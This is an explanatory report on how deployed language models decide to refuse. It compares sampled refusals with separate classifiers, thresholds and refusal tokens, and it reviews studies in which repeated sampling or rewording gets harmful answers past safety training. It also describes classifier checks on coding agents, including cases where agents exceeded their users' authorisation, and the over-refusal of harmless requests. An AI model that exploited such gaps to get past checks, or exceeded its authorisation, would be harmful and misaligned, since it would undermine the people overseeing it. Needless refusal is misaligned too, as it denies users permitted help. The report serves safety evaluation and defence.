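# Separating refusal decisions from sampled text in deployed language models

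## What a refusal is and where it can be decided

A refusal is a response in which an AI system declines to do what the user asked. Chatbots and coding assistants built on large language models refuse requests for malware, dangerous laboratory methods and many other things their developers' policies prohibit. The user usually sees a sentence or two of apology, but two different mechanisms can produce it. In a sampled refusal, the model writes the refusal itself, token by token, as it writes everything else. In a separate check, a component outside the sampled text judges the conversation and can stop the answer, regardless of what the model was about to write.

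Commercial systems use both, and programmers who build on them can see the difference. Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds of refusal for its Claude models. A refusal that the model writes arrives as ordinary text. When a classifier (here, a program that labels content as allowed or not allowed) intervenes, the response has the stop reason "refusal". Input that fails a validation check returns an error code. So a program that calls Claude can recognise a classifier's refusal from a single field, but it has to interpret prose to recognise a refusal that Claude wrote.

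### How a model comes to write a refusal

A language model handles text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. From the text so far it computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, give the formula as

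pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting outside the model itself. Their worked example is a customer-support agent with a refund request in front of it and a toy vocabulary of four possible next tokens.

| Next token | Raw score | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
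| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. The software divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token and as long as that token's probability. It then generates a pseudo-random number and picks the token whose segment contains it. With the same model and the same scores, this agent denies the refund about one time in fifty at T = 1 and about one time in thirteen at T = 2. Greedy decoding instead always picks the most probable token, and sampling approaches it as the temperature falls towards zero.

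The software then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation, so tokens chosen early strongly affect the rest of the answer. An answer that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, and the first step of a recipe will probably be followed by the second.

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding it for refusing them, and adjusting its weights until the tokens that open a refusal score highly after such requests. This makes refusal the likely output, and good training makes it very likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September 2026, reports a safe response rate of 0.998 on severe biology prompts, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On harmless biology prompts, Astra avoided needless refusal in 0.978 of cases, slightly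 worse than its predecessor's 0.989.

Those figures are shares across a set of prompts, so they don't show whether the missing 0.2% consists of a few prompts that Astra always answers badly or many that it occasionally answers badly. The difference matters when a user can retry. If a model refuses a given prompt with probability 0.99 on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one answer in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found such variation in four small open models, where between 18 and 28% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, changed category between refusal, partial answer and full answer as the random seed and temperature changed.

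### One request on its way through a system

Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands as well as write, to find a weakness in a company's login page and write code that exploits it. The user may be a thief or the company's own security tester, and the text of the request is the same in both cases.

A check can read a request and refuse it before the model writes anything. The sample response in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* has an empty content field, zero output tokens, and "cyber" as the policy area. Refusing at this point uses little compute and exposes no partial answer. But the check can judge only the request, and Anthropic warns that benign cybersecurity work can also trigger the cyber category.

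**Inside the model.** If the request gets through, the model begins to compute and may refuse in its sampled text. A probe can also act at this stage. It is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers from which the token scores are computed. OpenAI runs classifiers of this type on Astra for higher-risk uses. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the probe only triggers a pause in the text on its way to the user. Another check then judges whether the content is harmful, and the system either blocks the answer or resumes sending it.

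**During streaming.** Most chat products show an answer while the model is still writing it, and a check can run at the same time. *FreoStream* (2026) formally defines a check that takes the user's input, the tokens so far and the newest token at each step, and returns a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). The check cannot see later tokens, so a paragraph that opens with an attack may turn out to be about how to repair the login page. Judging whole sentences is one compromise. The guard around *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, checks each complete sentence before forwarding it, and *SentGuard* (2026) checks sentences while the model keeps writing, so the user waits less. A refusal in mid-stream can still leave a partial answer. Anthropic tells developers to discard it, but the user may have already read it.

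**After generation.** The PLLuM guard can also wait for the complete answer and run all its tests in one pass. This lets it check the whole answer, but the user sees nothing until the check is finished. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a design for protecting AI agents, also puts its final check here, before the user sees the response. According to the paper, this check can block a forbidden answer even when an attack has already influenced the agent that wrote it.

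**Before a tool is used.** A coding agent's output may be a command, which has no effect until other software runs it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a series of checks decides whether that happens. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fixed list allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading files, and edits inside the user's project are also allowed. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier. In the example, the agent could read the login page's source code without approval, but the classifier would have to approve a command that attacks the live server. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three denials in a row, or twenty in total, the system stops and turns to a human. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced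 in August that new sessions on most of the company's paid plans would start in this mode.

Several components can therefore make separate decisions about one request, each using different information. The classifier in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because a persuasive rationalisation might influence the classifier's decision.

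### Scores, thresholds and errors

Many separate checks produce a score that rises with the estimated chance of harm. The operator sets a threshold, and a score at or above it produces a flag, a verdict that the system should block the exchange, reroute it or examine it further. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) gives this rule for a check on finished answers. If t(x, y) is the estimated probability that answer y to prompt x is unsafe, and τ is the threshold, the system shows y when t(x, y) < τ and returns a refusal otherwise.

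Such a check can go wrong in two ways. Take 100 invented requests, 10 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless requests | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All requests | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the check flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful requests that it lets through, here 2 of 10, or 20%. The share of flags that are mistaken is a separate figure, here 9 of 17, which is more than half because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. If only one request in a thousand were harmful and both rates stayed the same, over 99% of the check's flags would be mistaken.

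A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Ball and Haupt account for both the harm to a user who loses a safe answer and the harm to society when an unsafe answer gets out. The difficulty in choosing a threshold is deciding how to weigh these harms against each other.

Anthropic has published false positive and false negative rates for the classifier in Claude Code, which works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, and a slower stage then judges whatever the filter flags, with written reasoning. In 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower stage reduced this to 0.4%, but it also raised the false negative rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. Fifty-two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely,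 but the direction is clear enough, and the rate also rose on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, from 1.8% to 5.7%.

Sampled refusals also have error rates. The Astra figures for biology amount to roughly 0.2% false negatives and 2.2% false positives on OpenAI's test prompts. But a sampled refusal has no explicit threshold that the operator can adjust after training. OpenAI has partly addressed this by training Astra to have a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts it considers risky. This lets OpenAI choose between only two boundaries, and it had to train the model for each.

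### Three meanings of "deterministic"

Calling sampled refusals random and separate checks deterministic is ambiguous, because "deterministic" can mean that the procedure makes no random draw, that it gives the same result on every run, or that its result is correct. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

Greedy decoding and comparing a score with a threshold involve no random draws, but their results can still vary. Computers round when they add, so (a + b) + c may differ very slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of addition on a busy server depends on how many requests it processes together. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab in which this changing load is the main reason identical requests get different outputs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested OpenAI's API with thousands of fixed-seed completions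 and found rare divergences, concentrated at a small number of token positions. Conversely, sampling with a fixed seed uses a pseudo-random draw but, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, gives the same text each time if the model, input, settings and numerical conditions stay the same.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this noise in token probabilities and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The noise should therefore matter for borderline requests but not for those the model is almost certain to refuse. A separate check that computes its score with a neural network is presumably subject to the same rounding, but its decision will change only when the score is very close to the threshold.

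A refusal check can be deterministic and still be wrong. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) used multiple-choice questions to separate consistency from correctness, since one-letter answers make both easy to check. Suppose a refusal check is a single line of code that blocks every message containing the word "exploit". It draws no random numbers and returns the same verdict on the same message every time, on any machine. But it will always block a student who asks how Victorian mill owners exploited children, and always let through a request for malware that doesn't use the word.

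Moving the refusal decision from the sampled text to a separate check can remove random sampling from the decision and, with some engineering, make it repeatable. Whether the decision is correct depends on the check. The developer gains a score to record and a threshold to adjust without retraining the model, but also takes on a second component that makes its own errors and can only block an answer, not write a better one. The rest of this report examines these gains and losses, and which kinds of request justify the change.

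## Refusals as sampled text: how often they change

Most safety tests take one response to each harmful prompt and report how often the model refused. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* with 200 prompts and 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and found that the models complied fully or partly 21% of the time. But a user can ask again, and if the model draws its refusal at random, the next draw may be an answer. The chance that a persistent user gets an answer therefore depends on how likely the model is to answer that particular prompt on each try, and on the number of tries.

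### Repeated tries

Let p be the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt on one try. With probability 1 − p the response is safe. If the tries are independent, the probability that all n responses are safe is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one harmful answer is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a model that fails on this prompt one time in a thousand (p = 0.001), the results are as follows.

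| Tries | Calculation | Chance of at least one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.999 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ | 63.2% |

If each try has a chance p of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in n tries is roughly n × p while that product is small. The approximation fails as the product approaches 1. When p is 1 in 1,000, a thousand tries yield one harmful answer on average, but some series of a thousand yield two or three and 37% yield none. The chance of at least one reaches 95% only after about 3,000 tries.

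The same arithmetic applies to a whole service. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, imagine a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It would produce one such output a day on average, and at least one on about 63% of days.

It is reasonable to assume that tries are independent when each one starts a new conversation with the same wording. Within a single conversation, the model computes its next probabilities from text that includes the earlier refusal, so p changes. An operator may also notice a user who sends the same request a thousand times.

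The formula also shows that a run of safe responses can't establish that p is zero. If p is 0.1, five tries will produce five safe responses 59% of the time. Even a hundred safe responses in a row would occur about one time in twenty if p were 0.03.

### Why the average over prompts behaves differently

Safety tests use many prompts, and p varies between them. Here are three invented sets of 1,000 prompts, each with an average p of 0.001.

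| How the risk is spread | Prompts answered harmfully at least once: 1 try each | 100 tries each | 1,000 tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 prompts have p = 0.001 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| Ten have p = 0.1, the rest p = 0 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| One has p = 1, the rest p = 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A test with one try per prompt can't distinguish these three cases. In all three, the expected number of harmful answers is the average p times the number of responses, so an operator can use the average to predict the number of incidents in ordinary traffic. But the average is a poor guide to what a persistent user can get from one prompt.

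The chance p that a single attempt succeeds often varies between prompts by many orders of magnitude. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected when attempts are independent. The average over prompts shrank much more slowly, as a power law, because a few prompts with a tiny p took very many attempts to jailbreak.

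If p, the chance that a single try produces a harmful answer, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, the expected share of prompts still unanswered after k tries is the integral of (1 − p)ᵏ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). Going from 100 tries to 1,000 reduces that share from about 1% to 0.1%. For a single prompt with p = 0.01, the same increase reduces the chance of no harmful answer from 37% to 0.004%. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, the unanswered share eventually falls in proportion to k⁻ᵇ. Llama 3 8B was an exception in their data because every prompt succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of prompts with very low p to slow the average decline.

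Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how averages differ from results on single prompts. At a low temperature of 0.2, they ran each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety test based on regulations and company policies, five times, and then 150 times in a separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 tries | 7.50% | 0.63% |
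| Unsafe responses, 150 tries | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe response, 5 tries | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe response, 150 tries | 1,554 | 290 |

Five tries per prompt were enough to estimate the average failure rate, but further tries doubled the number of prompts known to fail for Qwen and more than tripled it for Gemma. Within 150 tries, 27% of the 5,694 prompts had failed at least once for Qwen. If every prompt had carried Qwen's average risk of 7.5%, practically all of them would have failed. The risk is therefore concentrated in a minority of prompts, but that minority is larger than a short test finds.

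The hidden failures were partly predictable. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the five-try results and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% expected in a random tenth. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked nearly as well. Such rankings are useful to a developer with a limited testing budget, though most hidden failures lay outside the top tenth.

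### How often decisions flip

Larsen's study of refusal stability appeared in December 2025, and the figures here come from the October 2026 revision. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts from two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), for a total of 70,080 responses. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

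Larsen's Safety Stability Index for a prompt is the fraction of its 20 labels that match the most common one. One request for copyrighted text drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. The index is 1 if all the labels agree and cannot fall below about a third. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is under 0.8. A flip is a weaker condition, since only one of the 20 labels has to differ.

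| Model | Mean index | Prompts with a flip | Unstable prompts | Responses that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 10.4% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 11.8% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 12.0% | 81.3% |

Many of these flips are between a refusal and a hedged, partial answer. The average flip rate over the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, and to 17.8% when Larsen counted them as compliance. The flip rate also depends on the judge. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 32% instead of 27.3%. For the two models that both judges labelled, the rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed. That filter may also discard genuine variation, so the true rate could be above or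 below 17.5%.

Instability varied widely with the subject of the request. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable (mean index 0.568), compared with 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Larsen assigned these categories afterwards by keyword, so they are rough, but the gap is too wide for misclassification to explain. Reciting a song or a page of a novel is harmful in some circumstances and ordinary in others, and training presumably gave the models no clear rule for telling these apart. A high flip rate on copyright requests is weak evidence that a model will sometimes explain how to build a weapon.

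Larsen also calculated how many queries a user would need, on average, to get full compliance. The median was two across the 454 combinations of prompt and model, out of 3,504, in which at least one of the 20 responses complied. This excludes combinations with a low p that happened to produce no compliance in 20 tries, which are the ones that would require the most queries.

All four models are small, and Larsen ran them without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployed product usually adds). Evidence on individual decisions by larger commercial models is thin. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports one case in which researchers repeatedly asked models to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs and later in 3 of 20. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on Anthropic's website, but the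 same version gave the claim a score of 25 every time through the programming interface. These results show that flips occur in a large deployed model, but they come from a single borderline request with no dangerous content and don't establish how common flips are.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

Twenty responses will almost certainly miss a failure that happens one time in five thousand. In April 2026, Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses at temperature 1.0 to each of the 313 forbidden requests in StrongREJECT, another standard test set, without using any jailbreak. A judge model scored every response from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. For comparison, they also generated one greedy answer per request.

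| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to about 5 of the 313 requests, and it gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples to about 232. The ranking of the models can also change with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen up to about a thousand samples, and more after that.

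With so many samples, even rare errors by the judge matter. If the judge mislabelled one safe response in 10,000, it would report a harmful answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave one. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge is more accurate than this. Even if Olmo's 17.9% were all mistakes, the judge would have been wrong on only about 2 responses in 100,000. That error rate could not explain Llama's 74% unless Llama's safe responses are much easier to mistake for harmful ones.

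Sampling 10,000 responses for each request is too expensive for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues developed a cheaper method based on importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. It works by sampling from a different model, one that produces the rare event often, and correcting for the difference. They first make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations away from refusal. They sample answers from this version, and the judge marks each one as harmful (h = 1) or not (h = 0). Each harmful answer then receives a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The estimate of p from k samples is

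p ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ [ P_original(xᵢ) / P_sampled(xᵢ) ] h(xᵢ)

Suppose the unsafe version writes 500 answers, of which 250 are harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times less probable under the original model. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/5,000, so together they add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives p = 0.0001. Five hundred samples from the original model would contain a harmful answer only about 5% of the time, so ordinary sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

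The estimate is correct on average if the unsafe version can produce every answer that the original can. It is precise only if the unsafe version's harmful answers resemble those the original would give. Otherwise, a few answers with enormous weights dominate the sum. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the two models close, for instance by mixing their probabilities, and use a tenth of the requests to choose the mixture. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using ten to twenty times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, could use it on a closed model.

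They also used it to measure the effect of wording. A language model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to deceive the target. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewrite. This pair is extreme, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common. The p in the formula therefore applies only to one exact wording. A user who rephrases the request changes p, and may need far fewer tries than the formula predicts for the original.

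### An answer without refusal words need not be harmful

Many tests count a response as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as an apology. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed in October that this method can be badly wrong when responses are sampled repeatedly. They gave Llama 2 7B each of 50 harmful AdvBench requests 100 times, with unchanged wording. The temperature was 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models.

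The model failed on all 50 requests under keyword matching, because each request had at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. The failure rate was 50% when a second language model scored how specific and convincing each response was. One of the researchers read the responses and informally judged the rate to be about 42%, without written criteria. Some of the responses behind the extra failures were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

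The lower figures are still high. In the main test, which used one response to each of the same requests, none of the three automated evaluators found any failures. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers unlikely but not impossible. They leave open how much of the increase is due to this and how much to odd outputs that the evaluator misjudges, which are more likely to appear as the number of samples grows.

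The definition of failure can also change how models compare. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sampled 90 prompts 100 times each at temperature 0. Counting only harmful content, Gemma 3n failed in 5.4% of responses and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B in 1.3%, a ratio of about four. When Broadwater also counted inadequate refusals, the rates were 19.5% and 1.7%, and the ratio rose to about eleven. Adding gibberish, which may be a product defect but doesn't give anyone harmful help, raised GPT-OSS's rate to 7.8% and lowered the ratio to about two and a half.

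### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

Setting the temperature to zero, or greedy decoding, reduces flips. In Larsen's study, the share of prompts whose label varied between seeds averaged 19.4% at temperature 1.0 and 7.8% at temperature 0. But a lower temperature isn't always safer. In Broadwater's test, GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8, though most of its failures at temperature 0 were gibberish.

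Temperature zero does not make the output fully repeatable either, because the rounding differences described earlier remain. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) traces them to the kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic. Kernels add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that the server processes together), so the rounding changes with the server's load. For language models, Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor a thousand times gives identical results.

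Thinking Machines asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Differences in the last digits of two nearly equal token scores had reversed their order, and everything after that token could then diverge. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* still described this behaviour in November 2026.

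A model's wording changes between runs much more often than its decision whether to refuse. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that only 12 to 58% of greedy responses were identical from one run to the next, while the refusal verdict changed in 1.0 to 4.3% of cases. The verdict changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out in the average. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) isolated the effect of batching on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Automated scoring flagged 0.51% of safety decisions as changed. Kadadekar reviewed 63 candidate changes by hand and found that only 17 were real. Many of the others were reworded refusals. The corrected rate over the whole test was about 0.16%. A broader test of 15 models, scored automatically, found rates between 0 and 2.39%.

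Larsen's rates at temperature 0 are higher, between 5 and 12% depending on the model. Larsen counted any change among three labels over five runs, and some of the changes came from the judge, which ran at a temperature above zero. The judge gave different labels to the same text for 9 of 154 Qwen 2.5 prompts with five identical responses. Kadadekar's hand-checked figure is probably closer to how often batching alone switches a response between refusal and answer, at least for small models. GPT-5.1 Chat also refused inconsistently at temperature 0 when asked to score the pseudo-scientific claim, a borderline request.

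Engineers can remove the effect of batching by using kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines wrote such kernels, and all 1,000 Feynman answers came out identical. In Kadadekar's test, 22 of 55 suspect decisions flipped on standard software and none did with kernels of this type. These kernels are slower. A batch of 1,000 short requests to an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best deterministic version, which Thinking Machines had not yet fully optimised.

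A model that always gives the same response to a request can still give a harmful one. Suppose that after some harmful request the first token of an answer has probability 0.6 and the first token of a refusal 0.4. Sampling at temperature 1 gives a refusal 40% of the time, while greedy decoding gives an answer every time. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.2-1B gave harmful answers to 16.6% of the StrongREJECT requests, and more consistent kernels would only ensure that every user received the same harmful answers. A more stable model is also not necessarily more cautious. In Larsen's results, Gemma was the most stable of the four models and refused least often, although most of its non-refusals were partial answers. Greedy decoding also does not stop a user from rephrasing the request.

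If the probabilities of complying and refusing were 0.4 and 0.6 instead, greedy decoding would always produce a refusal, and the user would see the same text as if the probability of refusing were 99.9%. The text doesn't show how close the decision was, but an operator could still see this in the model's probabilities and compare them with a threshold.

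## Reading the refusal decision from the model itself

An operator may want to compare a chatbot's probability of refusing with a threshold, but this probability is hard to read from an ordinary model. It is split among openings such as "I'm sorry", "I can't" and "Unfortunately", and some helpful answers also begin with "I". A developer can solve this by training the model to start every refusal with a special token that has no other use. The software hides this token from users and removes it from anything they type. The token's probability at the start of a response is then the model's probability of refusing, which the operator can read before the model generates any text.

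Instead of sampling this choice, the software can refuse whenever the probability of refusal exceeds a threshold, so a request that the model would refuse 99% of the time gets a refusal every time. The operator can also forbid the token for trusted testers who need to see what the model would do if its refusals failed.

### Two thresholds and three requests

A developer may want to be stricter about dangerous requests than about rude ones. Suppose the model has one token for refusing rude requests and another for refusing dangerous ones. The software refuses if the probability of the rudeness token is above 50% or that of the danger token is above 1%. The probabilities below are invented.

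| Request | Politeness token | Danger token | With sampling | With thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke about a nationality | 0.80 | 0.001 | Refusal about 80% of the time | Always a refusal |
| A rude limerick about the user's boss | 0.30 | 0.001 | Refusal about 30% of the time | Always an answer |
| Which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed | 0.01 | 0.04 | Refusal about 5% of the time | Always a refusal |

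For the joke and the limerick, the thresholds make the software always do what the model usually does. But they block the cleaning products request, which the model would nearly always answer, because a 4% chance of a danger refusal is enough. This stops both people who want to make the gas and people who want to know what not to keep under the sink. Even a low threshold can miss a dangerous request. If such a request gave the danger token a probability of only 0.005, the software would answer it every time, whereas sampling would refuse it about once in 200 tries.

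### Training a model with refusal tokens

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained such a model in *Refusal Tokens*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ordinary conversations, about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 contrast examples (harmless requests that resemble ones the model should refuse). Every training response began with either a "refuse" token or a "respond" token. In a second version, five tokens replaced the "refuse" token, one for each reason to refuse. Only one reason was safety, and the others included requests for the model's personal opinions and questions with no definite answer.

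With a single refusal token, the software starts a refusal when the token's probability is above the threshold. With five, it finds the most probable refusal token and writes it if the operator has set a threshold for that category and the token's probability is above it. Otherwise it writes the most probable token overall. In both versions, the model then continues the text.

The test had 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 contrast requests that it should answer. These are the refusal rates for three of the five categories and for the contrast requests.

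| Version | Personal opinions | No definite answer | Unsafe | Contrast (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, sampled | 87.8% | 85.8% | 99.5% | 13.3% |
| One token, threshold 0.1 | 93.8% | 88.5% | 100% | 22.8% |
| Five tokens, sampled | 85.2% | 85.6% | 99.2% | 11.6% |
| Five tokens, threshold 0.1 for the first two categories | 90.1% | 93.6% | 98.7% | 11.9% |

A single low threshold made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Separate thresholds improved the two weakest categories with almost no such increase, though Jain and colleagues chose them using the same test requests, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. Refusal of unsafe requests could improve only slightly, since the model already refused over 99% of them with sampling alone. The tokens also helped without any threshold. A model trained on the same data without them refused 18.2% of the contrast requests, compared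 with 13.3% for the single-token version, and refused fewer requests in every category where refusal was correct.

The token does not fully determine what follows. A judge model classed 29 of the single-token model's 1,048 responses that began with "refuse" as answers, and 46 of the 323 that began with "respond" as refusals. Many of the 29 first said that an AI has no opinions and then answered. When sampled five times per request, the model gave the same type of response every time for 87% of requests, compared with 81% for the model without tokens. An operator who wants certainty on dangerous requests can send a fixed refusal message when the probability is above the threshold, instead of letting the model continue.

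Jain and colleagues also compared the refusal rates predicted by the token's probability with the rates they observed. The average gap was 27 percentage points, or 23 after they rescaled the probabilities. A 1% threshold therefore doesn't correspond to a 1% chance of refusal, so the operator has to measure errors to choose a threshold. Even an accurate probability would only describe what the model tends to do, which may differ from what it should do.

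### Scoring a model that has no refusal token

An operator can get a similar score from an unmodified model, as Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, showed. For each model they searched for five openings typical of refusals and five typical of helpful answers, using 30 harmful and 30 harmless requests. The score for a request x is

s(x) = (average log-probability of the refusal openings) − (average log-probability of the helpful openings)

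where each average is per token. The software flags the request if s(x) is above a threshold. The model has to process the request anyway, so scoring ten short openings adds only 3 to 15 milliseconds.

On five test sets, this method gave Qwen2.5-72B an average F1 score of 86.1 (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful requests flagged). The best guard models, separate language models trained to judge requests, scored 85.6. But on the test set with many jailbreaks, Qwen scored 81.5 and the best guard model scored 89.7. One would expect this gap because the method's score depends on how likely the model is to help, and a jailbreak that makes the model likely to help also makes the helpful openings more probable.

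The choice of openings also matters. On Qwen3-8B, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one only 30% of the time with handwritten openings, which is worse than chance, and 84% of the time with openings found by the search. Qwen3-8B is a reasoning model and writes out its thinking before it answers, so it is presumably unlikely to begin with an apology.

### A safety bit between the layers

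*Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) moved the decision inside the network by inserting a new module halfway up the layers of Llama 3.2 1B. The module computes a score from the lower half's activations for the whole prompt, then sets a safety bit to 1 (safe) if the score is above zero and to 0 otherwise. The upper half receives the bit as an extra input when it writes the response.

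They trained the module in two stages. First, they froze the original model and trained the module to classify 36,000 prompts, half of them unsafe. Then they paired each of 9,000 ordinary prompts with a helpful answer and a bit of 1, and again with a stock refusal and a bit of 0. The prompt was the same in both cases, so only the bit indicated which response the upper layers should write.

The switch itself works well. Feng and colleagues tested it on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. The model refused everything when the bit was fixed at 0 and answered 95% of the harmless prompts when it was fixed at 1, about the same as the original model.

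The classifier that sets the bit is much less reliable. When it made the decision, the model refused 99.5% of the harmful prompts but answered only about 32% of the harmless ones. For example, the model refused to explain how to kill (stop) a running Python process. Yet on held-out prompts from its training sources, the classifier separated safe from unsafe almost perfectly. Its safe training examples were everyday instructions, so it may have learned to react to alarming words.

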